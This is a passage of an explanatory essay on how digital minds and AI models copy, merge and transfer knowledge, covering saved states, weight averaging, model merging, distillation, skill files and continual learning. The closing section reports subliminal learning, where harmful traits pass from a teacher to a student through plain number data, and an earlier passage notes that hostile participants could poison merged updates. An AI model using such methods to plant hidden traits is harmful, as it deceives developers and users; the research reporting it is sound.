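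The amount of hardware ultimately limits the number of copies. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky writes that emulated people would have to pay for server time to go on existing or to copy themselves. Sotala, following the economist Robin Hanson, expects owners to keep making copies as long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs. Competition between the copies would then push their wages down to that cost. A population of digital minds could grow very fast until it had used up the available computers, and after that only as fast as people or machines could build more.

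### Starting again from a saved state

Shulman describes two ways in which the operators of emulated brains could profit from going back to a saved state.

People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how rested, distracted or bored they are. If the operators of an emulation saved its state regularly, they could find the moment when it worked best. They could then start a new copy from that moment for each short task and delete it when the task was done. If a task needed preparation, they could have one copy study the material, save its state, and start many copies from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

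That figure is a guess, since nobody has an emulation to test it on. The benefit may be smaller for AI systems because, as Sotala points out, designers need not build boredom into them. However, saving a prepared state is already practical. A developer can save a language model's state after it has read a long manual, then start any number of conversations from there without the model having to process the manual again.

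Shulman expects more from the other use, finding better ways to teach. Operators could make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, teach each group of copies by a different method, and test them all. They would use the copy that did best as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. They could do the same with software changes that mimic drugs or surgery. Shulman expects most of these changes to damage the mind and a few to improve it.

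Researchers who compare two ways of teaching reading have to use different children, because a child cannot learn to read for the first time twice. They need many children for the differences between them to average out. Copies of a digital mind restored from the same saved state all start with the same memories and abilities, so any difference in their results comes from the teaching method or from chance.

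Shulman's procedure also avoids a problem human populations face in Henrich's model, where a skill declines if too few people learn it. If every new teaching method fails, the operators still have the saved original, so even a small group of copies need not become less skilled. Exact copying alone would improve nothing, but the procedure teaches copies in different ways and then duplicates the most successful copy exactly.

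The gains would still diminish as the number of copies rose. If the copies' results follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Running a thousand times as many copies would therefore make the gain only about 50% larger. Part of the winner's score will also be luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in test scores, the best scorer out of 1,000 will on average be only about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in skill. Each round can only be as good as its test, and a copy may do well by learning what the examiners look for. Some methods will also work only for the mind on which the operators tried them.

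Restoring a digital mind also erases whatever it learned after the save, so an emulation that returns to its best state every hour can't build on the previous hour's work. To get the benefits of both restoring and learning, its operators have to decide which experiences are worth keeping and save a new state after them. The emulations might also object to being deleted. Shulman argues that some would accept it as long as other copies carried on. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But survey answers are weak evidence of whether someone would agree to be deleted many times a day.

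### Sotala's four advantages

Copying is the first of four "co-operative advantages" that Sotala thinks digital minds could have over people, and perfect cooperation is the second. In a large group of people, each person has a reason to leave others to do work that benefits everybody. Sotala suggests that copies with the same goals and no self-interest would not have this problem. They would also avoid Miu and colleagues' refinement paradox, because a copy that cares only about the group's success can spend a week improving a tool and not mind that the others benefit without doing the work.

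The third advantage is better communication. People misunderstand one another partly because they attach different ideas to the same words. Copies of one mind would attach much the same ideas to each word, and digital minds might also exchange more information at once than speech allows. The fourth advantage is the transfer of skills. If a mind stored a skill in a self-contained module, it could give that module to others without copying the rest of its knowledge. Sotala mentions an extreme case, proposed by Nick Bostrom, in which a whole population relies on a few shared skill modules and hardly anyone learns anything alone.

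Sotala says the last three depend, to differing degrees, on how easily someone can understand and modify a digital mind. Copying requires only enough hardware, and nobody has to know what any number in the file does. Taking out one skill requires finding it and separating it from the rest, and removing self-interest requires knowing what produces it. Sotala cites Richard Loosemore's argument that this may be very hard, because the behaviour of a whole mind may not follow simply from the rules its parts obey. Designers could then still improve minds by trying many variations, but more slowly.

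In present neural networks, engineers often cannot identify the weights that hold one skill and nothing else. The case for easily copying a whole digital mind is therefore much stronger than the case for swapping individual skills. Copying does not guarantee cooperation, though. Sotala notes that uploads might be no better at working together than people are today. If so, copying them could leave them worse off, as many copies compete for the same jobs at falling wages.

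### What a copy lacks

Exact copies share the original's mistakes. If a medical model has learned a wrong dose, a million copies will recommend it on the same day. A human teacher might make the same mistake, but some pupils would mishear it, check it, or learn from somebody else. However, once someone notices the error and the developer corrects one copy, every other copy can have the correction as soon as the file arrives. Retraining a million doctors would take years.

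Knowledge also goes out of date. A restored mind knows nothing about what happened after it was saved, so an older backup has more to catch up on. A ten-year-old backup of an expert tax adviser would confidently give advice based on laws that no longer exist. Backups protect knowledge from accidents, but someone still has to keep teaching the mind to keep its knowledge useful.

Much of what a capable person relies on is outside their head. A copy of a Netsilik hunter's mind would know how to catch seals, but it would have no harpoon, no clothing and no companions to watch the seals' other breathing holes. Some outside knowledge, such as the notes and databases that an AI system uses, is also easy to copy. Relationships are harder to copy. A copy of a trusted family doctor would remember every patient, but the patients would have to decide which doctor to see and whether to trust both. Institutions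 are harder still. A hospital works partly because different people know different things, check one another and have the authority to act, so a thousand copies of any one of them would not make a second hospital.

Karnofsky expects copies of a person to think alike at first and to grow apart as their lives differ. Each will then know things that the others don't, and copying one of them again will not combine that knowledge. The most important difference between copying and teaching is that teaching can combine different people's knowledge in one mind. A doctor who learns statistics may see a connection between the two fields that no specialist in either would see. Copying a statistician produces a second statistician but does not teach the doctor any statistics.

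## Can digital minds that have learned different things be merged?

Developers of large AI systems already merge what different copies have learned, many thousands of times in a single training run, and lose nothing by it. This works because the copies start each step with the same weights and train separately for only that step. Copies that train separately for longer are harder to merge, and averaging their weights usually fails altogether for networks that never had weights in common.

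### Averaging at every step

To train a large model quickly, developers run many copies of it and give each a different share of the data. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training language models over the internet, describes the usual procedure. The copies begin each step with identical weights. Each copy calculates a gradient, which is a list of the slopes of its loss with respect to every weight. The copies then exchange gradients, average them and apply the same update, so they begin the next step identical again.

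The result is the same as if one model had learned from all the data, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. For example, a network might again have a single weight of 2 that multiplies its input. Copy A gets the input 2, for which the right answer is 6, and calculates a slope of −8. Copy B gets the input 1, for which the right answer is 3, and calculates a slope of −2. The average is −5, and a step size of 0.05 moves the weight in both copies to 2.25. For a single model trained on both examples, the average loss would also have a slope of −5, so the weight would move to 2.25 too. Apart from rounding errors, this holds for any number of copies and weights, as long as each copy handles an equal share of the examples.

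Each copy therefore learns from examples it never saw. Hinton's figure of a trillion bits refers to this exchange. People can't share learning this way, so two students who each read half of a textbook have to explain their halves to each other.

The drawback is that the copies have to communicate a lot. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training copies of a model with 10 billion weights in different places. The copies needed a link of about 105 gigabits a second, roughly a thousand times the speed of a home connection, to keep the machines computing even half the time. Every copy also has to wait for the slowest one.

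### Averaging less often

Copies can communicate less often by taking many steps alone before they combine their results. But the result then no longer exactly matches that of a single model, because after one step alone each copy calculates slopes from different weights. In the example, suppose A and B each take two steps before averaging. A moves from 2 to 2.4 and then 2.64, while B moves to 2.1 and then 2.19, so their average is 2.415. A single model that trained on both examples at each step would have reached 2.4375. The gap is small here, but it can grow as the copies' weights diverge.

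Federated averaging, which researchers at Google proposed in 2017, accepts this error so that devices can train on their own data and send only their weights. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") adapted the idea to language models in 2023. Each copy trains on different data for *H* steps, then calculates how far its weights have moved from the shared ones. The program averages these movements and applies the result to the shared weights with momentum, so part of the previous update carries over into the new one. All the copies then restart from the new shared weights.

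Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with averaging at every step, using the same total amount of text and an *H* of 30. The table shows how much higher (worse) or lower (better) DiLoCo's loss was on text the models had not seen.

| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
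| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The loss penalty from training copies apart shrinks as models grow. For the largest models, DiLoCo also cut total communication by a factor of more than 100. The negative numbers must come from DiLoCo's momentum step, not from separation, because DiLoCo with only one copy, which has nothing to merge, beat ordinary training by the same 0.2 per cent at 10 billion weights. Compared with that single copy, splitting the work between two copies did not measurably raise the loss, and splitting it among four raised it by about half a per cent.

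Later versions do not make the copies wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo team, Google, 2026) describes a method that divides the weights into 24 parts and merges one part across the copies at each step. A copy whose machine breaks down can rejoin later. Eight copies of a 5-billion-weight model, trained with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. When machines ran at different speeds, merging each copy as soon as it was ready, often alone, gave an average image score of 25.7. Waiting briefly for other copies to join raised it to 37.0.

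The method also works among strangers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. At least 70 participants contributed, about 17 at a time. The participants merged their changes every 30 steps, sending only the 64 largest from each block of 4,096, in rounded form, and holding back the rest for later rounds. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller, so most of the bits in a full exchange are evidently unnecessary. A program tested whether a participant's update improved the model and could leave out bad ones.

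The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 80.6 per cent against Meta's 84.3. Meta's model dates from 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as much text, and the two models differ in their data and training methods. The comparison shows that infrequent merging can produce a working model of this size, but it is little evidence of whether the method could produce one of today's best.

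In all these runs the copies did the same job, reading different parts of much the same collection of text, and returned to shared weights every few dozen steps. Digital minds working as lawyers, chemists and programmers would have much less in common and might go months between merges.

### Adding up what specialists learned

The nearest thing to such a workforce is a set of fine-tuned models, or "experts". Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a narrower task. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, trace the main ways of merging experts to a few earlier papers. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of fine-tuned models and called the result a "model soup". In 2023 Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, which adds up what each expert changed:

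θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

- θ is the full list of weights in the merged model.
- θ₀ is the list of weights in the base model.
- τ₁ is the first expert's weights minus the base model's, so it records what fine-tuning changed. τ₂ is the same for the second expert, and so on.
- λ is a single number that sets how strongly to apply the changes.

With *n* experts, setting λ to 1/*n* gives the plain average of their weights.

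It is not obvious that merging should work, since nobody trained the resulting network. In one explanation, the loss is the height of a landscape in which each weight is a direction. Experts with the same base model usually end up in the same valley, so the points between them also have low loss. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), places this geometry among the theoretical foundations of merging.

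Merged experts can still interfere with one another. Suppose a chemistry expert and a law expert differ from their base model in three weights:

| | Chemistry | Law | Merged, λ = 1 | Merged, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Weight 2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Weight 3 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.05 |

With λ at 1, the merged model keeps the chemistry expert's full change to weight 1, but weight 2 moves twice as far as it should for either expert. Setting λ to ½ corrects weight 2 but halves the change to weight 1. No value of λ suits both experts at weight 3, where the changes nearly cancel. A 2023 method called TIES drops the smallest changes, uses a vote among the rest to choose a direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. At weight 3 it would keep the +0.5, which suits chemistry but moves the weight the wrong way for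 law.

How much skill survives depends partly on how long the experts trained. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned one vision model on eight image tasks and one language model on seven language tasks. They stopped the experts after different numbers of steps and merged those that had trained equally long. These are the average accuracies with task arithmetic:

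| | 256 steps | 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Image experts, each on its own task | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| One model merged from all eight | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Language experts, each on its own task | 78.2% | 81.9% |
| One model merged from all seven | 73.7% | 70.1% |

Training the experts for longer improved them but made the model merged from them worse. The effect was stronger when fine-tuning changed only a small add-on to the network, a common way to save money. In that case, longer training cut the accuracy of image models merged with TIES from 66.9 to 50.7 per cent. Newer merging methods lost less accuracy. The best, Iso-C, reached 84.6 per cent on the image tasks, about five points below the fully trained experts. The researchers also gave the merged image models the right final layer for each task, which a working mind might not have.

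Adding more experts brings diminishing returns. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. They trained experts in nine fields, including algebra, chemistry and programming, and measured the average loss across the fields. If *k* is the number of experts, the loss closely followed

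*L* = *L*∞ + *A*/(*k* + *b*),

where *L*∞ is the level that the loss approaches as experts are added, *A* sets how much there is to gain by adding them, and *b* is a small correction. Six experts typically gave 90 per cent of the improvement that nine did. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) similarly reports that leading methods stop improving after about four to six models, and argues that there is a theoretical upper limit.

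Wang and colleagues explain the formula by splitting each expert's change into a part shared by all the experts and a part unique to that expert. As *k* grows, averaging cancels the unique parts and leaves the shared one, which determines *L*∞. This helps general ability but weakens rare skills. If a thousand copies each learned a different trade, a plain average would shrink any change that only one copy had made to a thousandth of its size. The nine experts may also have shared more than specialists normally would, since they all trained on solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1.

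Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are easier to merge. Their merged models' loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion, but much of this fall must come from better base models. The stronger evidence is that *A* stayed flat or shrank as models grew, so large models needed fewer experts to get close to their limit.

Merging brings smaller gains when strangers have fine-tuned the models for their own purposes. Hitit and colleagues tested four language models, each with twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions. On 16 general tests, the versions averaged 1.1 points below their base models. Merging all twelve by task arithmetic gave a model 1.0 point above the base, probably in part because their harmful quirks cancelled out. TIES gained only 0.1 points, and Iso-C, the best method in Horoi's image test, lost 5.4. A method that works well on experts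 with separate, well-defined tasks can therefore reduce performance when the tasks overlap or conflict. The tests measured general ability, so they do not show whether each version's special skill survived.

### Why networks with different starting points do not average

All these experts shared a base model. If two networks don't share one, averaging their weights can destroy even knowledge they have in common, as a very small example shows.

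A network takes one number, *x*, and passes it to two hidden units. The input weights are 1 and −1, so the units receive *x* and −*x*. The units are "rectified", which means that each outputs what it receives if that is positive, and otherwise outputs 0. The output weights are also 1 and −1, so the network computes

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) = *x*.

If *x* is 3, the units output 3 and 0, and the network outputs 3. If *x* is −3, they output 0 and 3, and the network outputs −3.

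Swapping the two units, along with their connections, changes both the input weights and the output weights to (−1, 1). The network still computes *x*, because the order of the units doesn't affect their sum. But averaging the two networks weight by weight sets all the input and output weights to 0. The merged network therefore outputs 0 for every input, although both originals compute *x* correctly.

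The units in a 1,000-unit layer can be arranged in 1,000! orders, a number with 2,568 digits. Two networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to end up with their units in the same order, even if they train on the same data. Experts fine-tuned from the same base model mostly avoid this mismatch because fine-tuning usually changes the units too little to reorder them.

Hitit and colleagues note that merging models with different bases requires aligning their units first. A program can look for pairs of units, one from each network, that have similar weights or respond similarly to the same inputs. It then reorders one network's units to match the other's, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. In the example, this undoes the swap, so the averaged network computes *x* again.

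Putting the units in the same order may not be enough. A network with input weights (2, −2) and output weights (½, −½) also computes *x*, and its units are already in the same order as the first network's. But the average of the two networks has input weights (1.5, −1.5) and output weights (0.75, −0.75), so it computes 1.125*x*. Ten such networks in a row would turn *x* into about 3.2*x*. A program can correct for this by rescaling the units before averaging.

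Alignment can pair only units that do roughly the same job. If one network recognises dogs with a single unit and another spreads the task over twenty, no reordering or rescaling will make them match. Networks with different numbers of layers do not have corresponding lists of weights to average. Such systems have to learn from each other's outputs instead.

Emulations of two different people would probably be in this position, since no two brains are wired alike. Copies of a single emulation would be more like experts with a common base model.

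### Joining two minds by connecting them

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose creating what they call a coalesced mind by connecting two brains rather than averaging them. The brains would communicate as parts of one brain do, until each mind could consciously use whatever the other knows.

Sotala and Valpola suggest three ways to connect minds. The first is to link living brains directly. The two halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, and Sotala and Valpola guess that joining two minds would take at least millions of connections. An implant they cite from 2006 had 96 electrodes. The second is to give each person an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain, and connect the extensions. The third is for people to become emulations first. Connecting a neuron in one person's brain to a neuron in another's would then be a software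 problem, perhaps little different from adding a connection within one brain.

This approach would avoid the problem of the swapped units, because the two brains keep their own neurons, which don't have to be matched up. But each side has to learn what the other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take a brain and an exocortex at least days, and more likely months or years. Coalescing is therefore much slower than adding up lists of weights, though it might preserve more of what each mind knew. The combined mind would also need as much hardware as the two separate ones.

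In one version of their proposal, which is closer to how AI systems train, several streams of thought would run at once on the same exocortex. They would share its synaptic weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons), so each could use what the others learned. Like copies that average their weights at every step, they would never have separate weights to reconcile.

Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they leave out many details of how merging would work, and nobody has tested it. They also describe obstacles that better engineering would not remove. Two minds may want different things, or discover after merging that they meant different things by a goal they thought they shared. People may have secrets. An enemy could build a flawed mind and send it to join a group, much as a hostile participant could send bad updates to Covenant-72B. Checking an update against a sample of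 text is fairly simple, but how to check a whole mind is much less clear.

### Can copies that do different jobs be reunited?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper on emulations, Hanson thinks that using only short-lived copies of one saved emulation, as Shulman suggests, could greatly reduce innovation. Once copies have adapted to different tasks, he writes, "there may be no easy way to merge their minds" into one that has all their adaptations. The copy that is best on average might also be much worse at each task than the best specialist in that task.

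Merging AI copies with a common origin takes little labour or computing, because a program only has to add up lists of numbers. But Hanson is right that the merged model does not keep everything. In Horoi's image test, when fine-tuning could change every weight, the best merged model from each method scored between 5 and 24 points below the fully trained experts.

Horoi and colleagues ranked the training images by difficulty and found that the hardest 30 per cent made up more than half of the images that the experts classified correctly but the merged model got wrong. The experts had learned the easy cases early and spent most of their later training on the hard ones, many of which they memorised. The changes this required were specific to each task and conflicted more with the other experts' changes. If the same happened to digital minds trained as doctors, the merged doctor would recognise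 the common diseases but miss many of the rare ones, which are a large part of why people consult specialists. Leaving the hardest images out of training made the merged models worse.

Developers have several ways around the problem, and one is to merge sooner. When Horoi and colleagues stopped training each language expert as soon as its progress levelled off, after 269 steps on average, the experts scored 81.3 per cent and a TIES merge of them scored 77.0 per cent. Experts trained for 2,048 steps scored only slightly higher, at 82.0 per cent, but their merge scored only 72.2 per cent.

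If the developers have kept the specialists' training data, they can also train one model on all of it. Wang and colleagues found that merging came close to the results of this joint training with a tiny fraction of the computation, so the choice depends partly on how much computation developers are willing to use. An emulation might have to live through the equivalent of each colleague's career to get the benefit of joint training.

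The developers can instead keep the specialists separate and send each question to the right one, much like the sharing of skill modules that Sotala describes. Horoi and colleagues combined small add-ons in this way and trained them further together. The final accuracy was still about two points lower when the add-ons had been trained too long beforehand.

Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger for copies that specialise for a long time and then merge once than for copies that do similar work and merge often. None of these experiments tested copies that do different jobs but merge every few dozen steps, which would be an obvious way to organise a workforce of AI systems. There are no measurements for emulations. Even if two copies started from the same saved state, nobody knows whether the changes in their synapses after a year of different work could be added together without damaging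 what either had learned.

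## How do AI systems that cannot merge teach one another?

Averaging weights does not work for models with different structures, and competing companies rarely share their weights with each other. Such models can still learn from one another's outputs, as people do. The main method is distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Models can also write instructions for one another, and researchers have found a way to pass part of a model's internal state to a different model.

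### Why a teacher's probabilities are worth more than its answer

A network that identifies animals in photographs gives each possible answer a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose it scores a photograph of a husky 6 for husky, 4 for wolf and 0 for cat. The probability of each answer is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these powers for all three answers. This gives 87.9 per cent for husky, 11.9 for wolf and 0.2 for cat.

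The probabilities contain more information than a human label for the photograph, which would be only the word "husky". *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that high probabilities for several answers suggest that the picture lies near the boundary between them. Here, the probabilities show that this husky looks somewhat like a wolf and hardly at all like a cat.

To pass this on, developers train the student to reduce the cross-entropy

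*L* = −(*q*₁ ln *p*₁ + *q*₂ ln *p*₂ + *q*₃ ln *p*₃),

where each *q* is the teacher's probability for an answer and each *p* is the student's. If they train on the label instead, *q* is 1 for husky and 0 for the others. The table compares two students.

| | Husky | Wolf | Cat | Loss using the label | Loss using the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.13 | 0.39 |

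Both students have the same loss when measured against the label, but A has a higher loss than the other student when measured against the teacher's probabilities. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises A's probability for wolf and lowers its probability for cat, whereas training on the label would lower both.

Hinton and two colleagues set out the usual procedure in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015):

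1. The developers choose a set of examples and run the teacher on them.
2. They divide the teacher's scores by a number *T*, the "temperature", before turning them into probabilities. With *T* at 2, cat rises from 0.2 to 3.5 per cent, so differences among the unlikely answers have more influence on training.
3. They train the student to match these probabilities, using the same temperature for its scores.
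4. If they have correct labels, they add a second loss for those. They also multiply the first loss by *T*², because a higher temperature shrinks its slopes by about that factor.

The labels help because a small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and it is better for its errors to lean towards the right answer.

A language model's "answers" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, so the teacher provides a probability for every token at each position in a text. The student can match these probabilities directly only if the two models share a vocabulary of tokens. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the alternative of training the student on text that the teacher wrote. This doesn't require access to the probabilities, but the student sees only the token that the teacher chose at each position.

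Training on the teacher's text also doesn't show the student what to do after a mistake. A student that takes a wrong step in a proof has to continue from a point that the teacher's proofs never reached. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher gives probabilities for each token, including those after the wrong step. The teacher's guidance may be poor there, since it too is continuing from an error. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that training on a stored set of the student's answers often works better than generating new ones during training.

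### How much ability gets through

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used on-policy distillation to teach mathematics to three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of problems. Its last column gives the share of problems that each student solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation.

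| Student's weights | Before | After | After, as a share of the teacher's accuracy | Solved at least once before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Answering directly (teacher 59.5%)* | | | | |
| 4 billion | 42.7% | 54.9% | 92% | 73.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 29.4% | 44.0% | 74% | 64.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 4.8% | 32.8% | 55% | 51.2% |
| *Reasoning at length (teacher 85.7%)* | | | | |
| 4 billion | 53.2% | 65.1% | 76% | 76.8% |
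| 1.7 billion | 35.8% | 39.2% | 46% | 66.4% |
| 0.6 billion | 23.8% | 29.4% | 34% | 59.1% |

Every student improved, but none could solve as many problems in one attempt as it had solved before distillation when given many attempts. Problems that a student had never solved before accounted for at most an eighth of its gain. Distillation therefore mostly made the students reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. There were two clear exceptions. On the hardest set, the largest student, when reasoning at length, went from solving 40 per cent of problems at least once to solving 70 per cent. On another set, the smallest student, when answering directly, went from 74.5 to 94.5 per cent because it learned to write its answer down.

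The smaller students also failed to learn when to stop reasoning. They often reached the right value early and then kept writing until they hit the length limit. The teacher rarely gave stopping a high probability except where a student had already stopped, so the training didn't teach students to stop anywhere new. These runs lasted at most 212 training steps and involved no large models, so the ceilings may be higher with longer training or larger models.

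Song and Zheng describe experiments in which improving the teacher helped the student at first, but improving it further made the student worse unless the student also got more training.

Distillation also works between competitors and needs only the teacher's text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, says that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. Translation turned these into 10,750 examples in two languages, which the researchers used to further train one of Alibaba's models. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with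 Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### Notes for the next instance

Distillation passes on what a model learned in training. Lessons an instance learns during use are harder to keep, because most deployed models have fixed weights and learn nothing lasting from their conversations (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, 2026). If a user explains how a firm files its invoices, the model can follow that system for the rest of the conversation. In the next conversation, the model won't know the system unless the model or the software around it has saved a note, or the developer has trained the lesson into the weights.

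*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, compares such notes to the summaries that a model writes when a conversation grows too long. In both cases the model compresses what it knows into text for a later instance. A skill file is a more organised kind of note, with instructions and sometimes code for one type of task.

Many instances can contribute to the same notes. In *RSIAgent* (2026), AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) work in parallel, each starting from the same copy of a shared memory. A separate agent checks their results, and then they update the memory one at a time, each seeing what the previous ones wrote. An agent can therefore notice that its lesson contradicts an earlier one, which a program that averages weights cannot do.

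Because the notes are text, a different model can use them. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with skill files that four other agents had written for controlling a simulated robot. Its first-attempt success rate rose from 12 per cent to between 42 and 66 per cent, depending on which agent had written the files. On a real robot, files written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the number of successes by the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 4 to 21 in 30 trials. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), files written by one agent raised another's score from 37.2 to 51.9 per cent, while files written by people raised it to 48.0 per cent.

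The average result is less impressive. *SkillGen* (2026) tested 120 combinations of a writer, a different reader and a set of tasks. The files improved the reader's score by more than 5 points in 42 per cent of cases and lowered it in 30 per cent. One reason is that readers differ. *Skill Transfer* (2026) found that a strong and a weak agent followed markedly different procedures when given the same file. The job also matters. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), using a file in a different professional role from the one it was developed for lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

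In the same paper, skills developed from the experience of several different models gave an accuracy of 73.1 per cent, while skills from any single model gave between 36.0 and 59.4 per cent. Weaker models were better sources than stronger ones, perhaps because their records contained more mistakes to learn from. Exact copies of the strongest model would have lacked both this variety and the extra mistakes.

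Notes can mislead a model that relies on them too much. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that saved experience reduced repeated exploration but also made agents more likely to skip checks that the current task needed.

### Learning new things without losing old ones

Training a lesson into a model's weights means the model doesn't have to reread a note, but it can damage what the model already knew. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. Training on a first task teaches it to turn 2 into 6, so *w* is 3. Training on a second task then teaches it to turn 1 into 1, which moves *w* to 1. The network can no longer do the first task, because it now turns 2 into 2.

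Training a neural network on new material can make it lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still affects large language models, whereas people mostly forget gradually. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that repeated fine-tuning weakens a model's knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Some of that loss is recoverable because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task.

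One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the small network, training on both tasks together moves *w* to 2.6, which gives 5.2 instead of 6 and 2.6 instead of 1. The network needs more capacity to get both right, such as the ability to add a constant. A weight of 5 and a constant of −4 would then give both correct answers.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that both replay and capacity matter in real models. They had a model generate its own replay examples, so nobody had to keep the original training data. This method almost eliminated forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge when they taught a model with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. It failed for a model with only 6 million weights that had trained on 100 billion tokens. They cite estimates that a language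 model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. If a book takes 500,000 bits, the smaller model had room for 24 to 48 books. It could add Spanish only by losing some of its English.

A model may also learn to recite a fact without being able to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts. After training on a bare statement of each fact, the models were much better at reciting it than at using it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4.

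As of late 2026, developers have only partly solved continual learning, the problem of adding knowledge over time without losing earlier knowledge. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Hou and colleagues describe a shift from changing weights towards keeping knowledge in memory and skill files. Nobody has yet shown which approach works better over an agent's working lifetime. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark designed to compare them, states that such comparisons exist "only in pieces".

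### What the receiver must have in common with the sender

| Channel | What sender and receiver must share | How long the knowledge lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a conversation | A language and enough background knowledge | Until the conversation ends |
| Memory or skill file | The same, plus similar tools and tasks | As long as the file, but each instance must read it |
| Training on the sender's text | A language; the receiver also needs spare capacity | Until further training overwrites it |
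| Training on the sender's probabilities | A vocabulary of tokens, or a way to match two vocabularies | Until further training overwrites it |
| Direct exchange of internal states | The same network, or a converter between the two | Until the conversation ends, unless someone saves the state |

The last channel passes a model's internal state directly instead of turning it into text. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Other instances of the same model can start from this cache, but a different model's cache has a different layout and its numbers represent information differently. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a method that converts one model's cache and combines it with another's. The method performed better than exchanging text across a range of tasks and was more efficient.

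This is the closest AI systems have come to Sotala and Valpola's proposal for connecting two minds. Both depend on learning what the other side's signals mean. Developers who want to connect many kinds of model may need many converters, whereas text works between any two models that can read it. The cache also records only one piece of reading, so it can give the receiver another model's understanding of a contract but does not make the receiver better at legal work in general.

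### A love of owls, passed on through numbers

A student model can also learn things from its teacher that nobody meant to include. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a GPT-4.1 model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another GPT-4.1 model on the numbers alone. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students in such experiments named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

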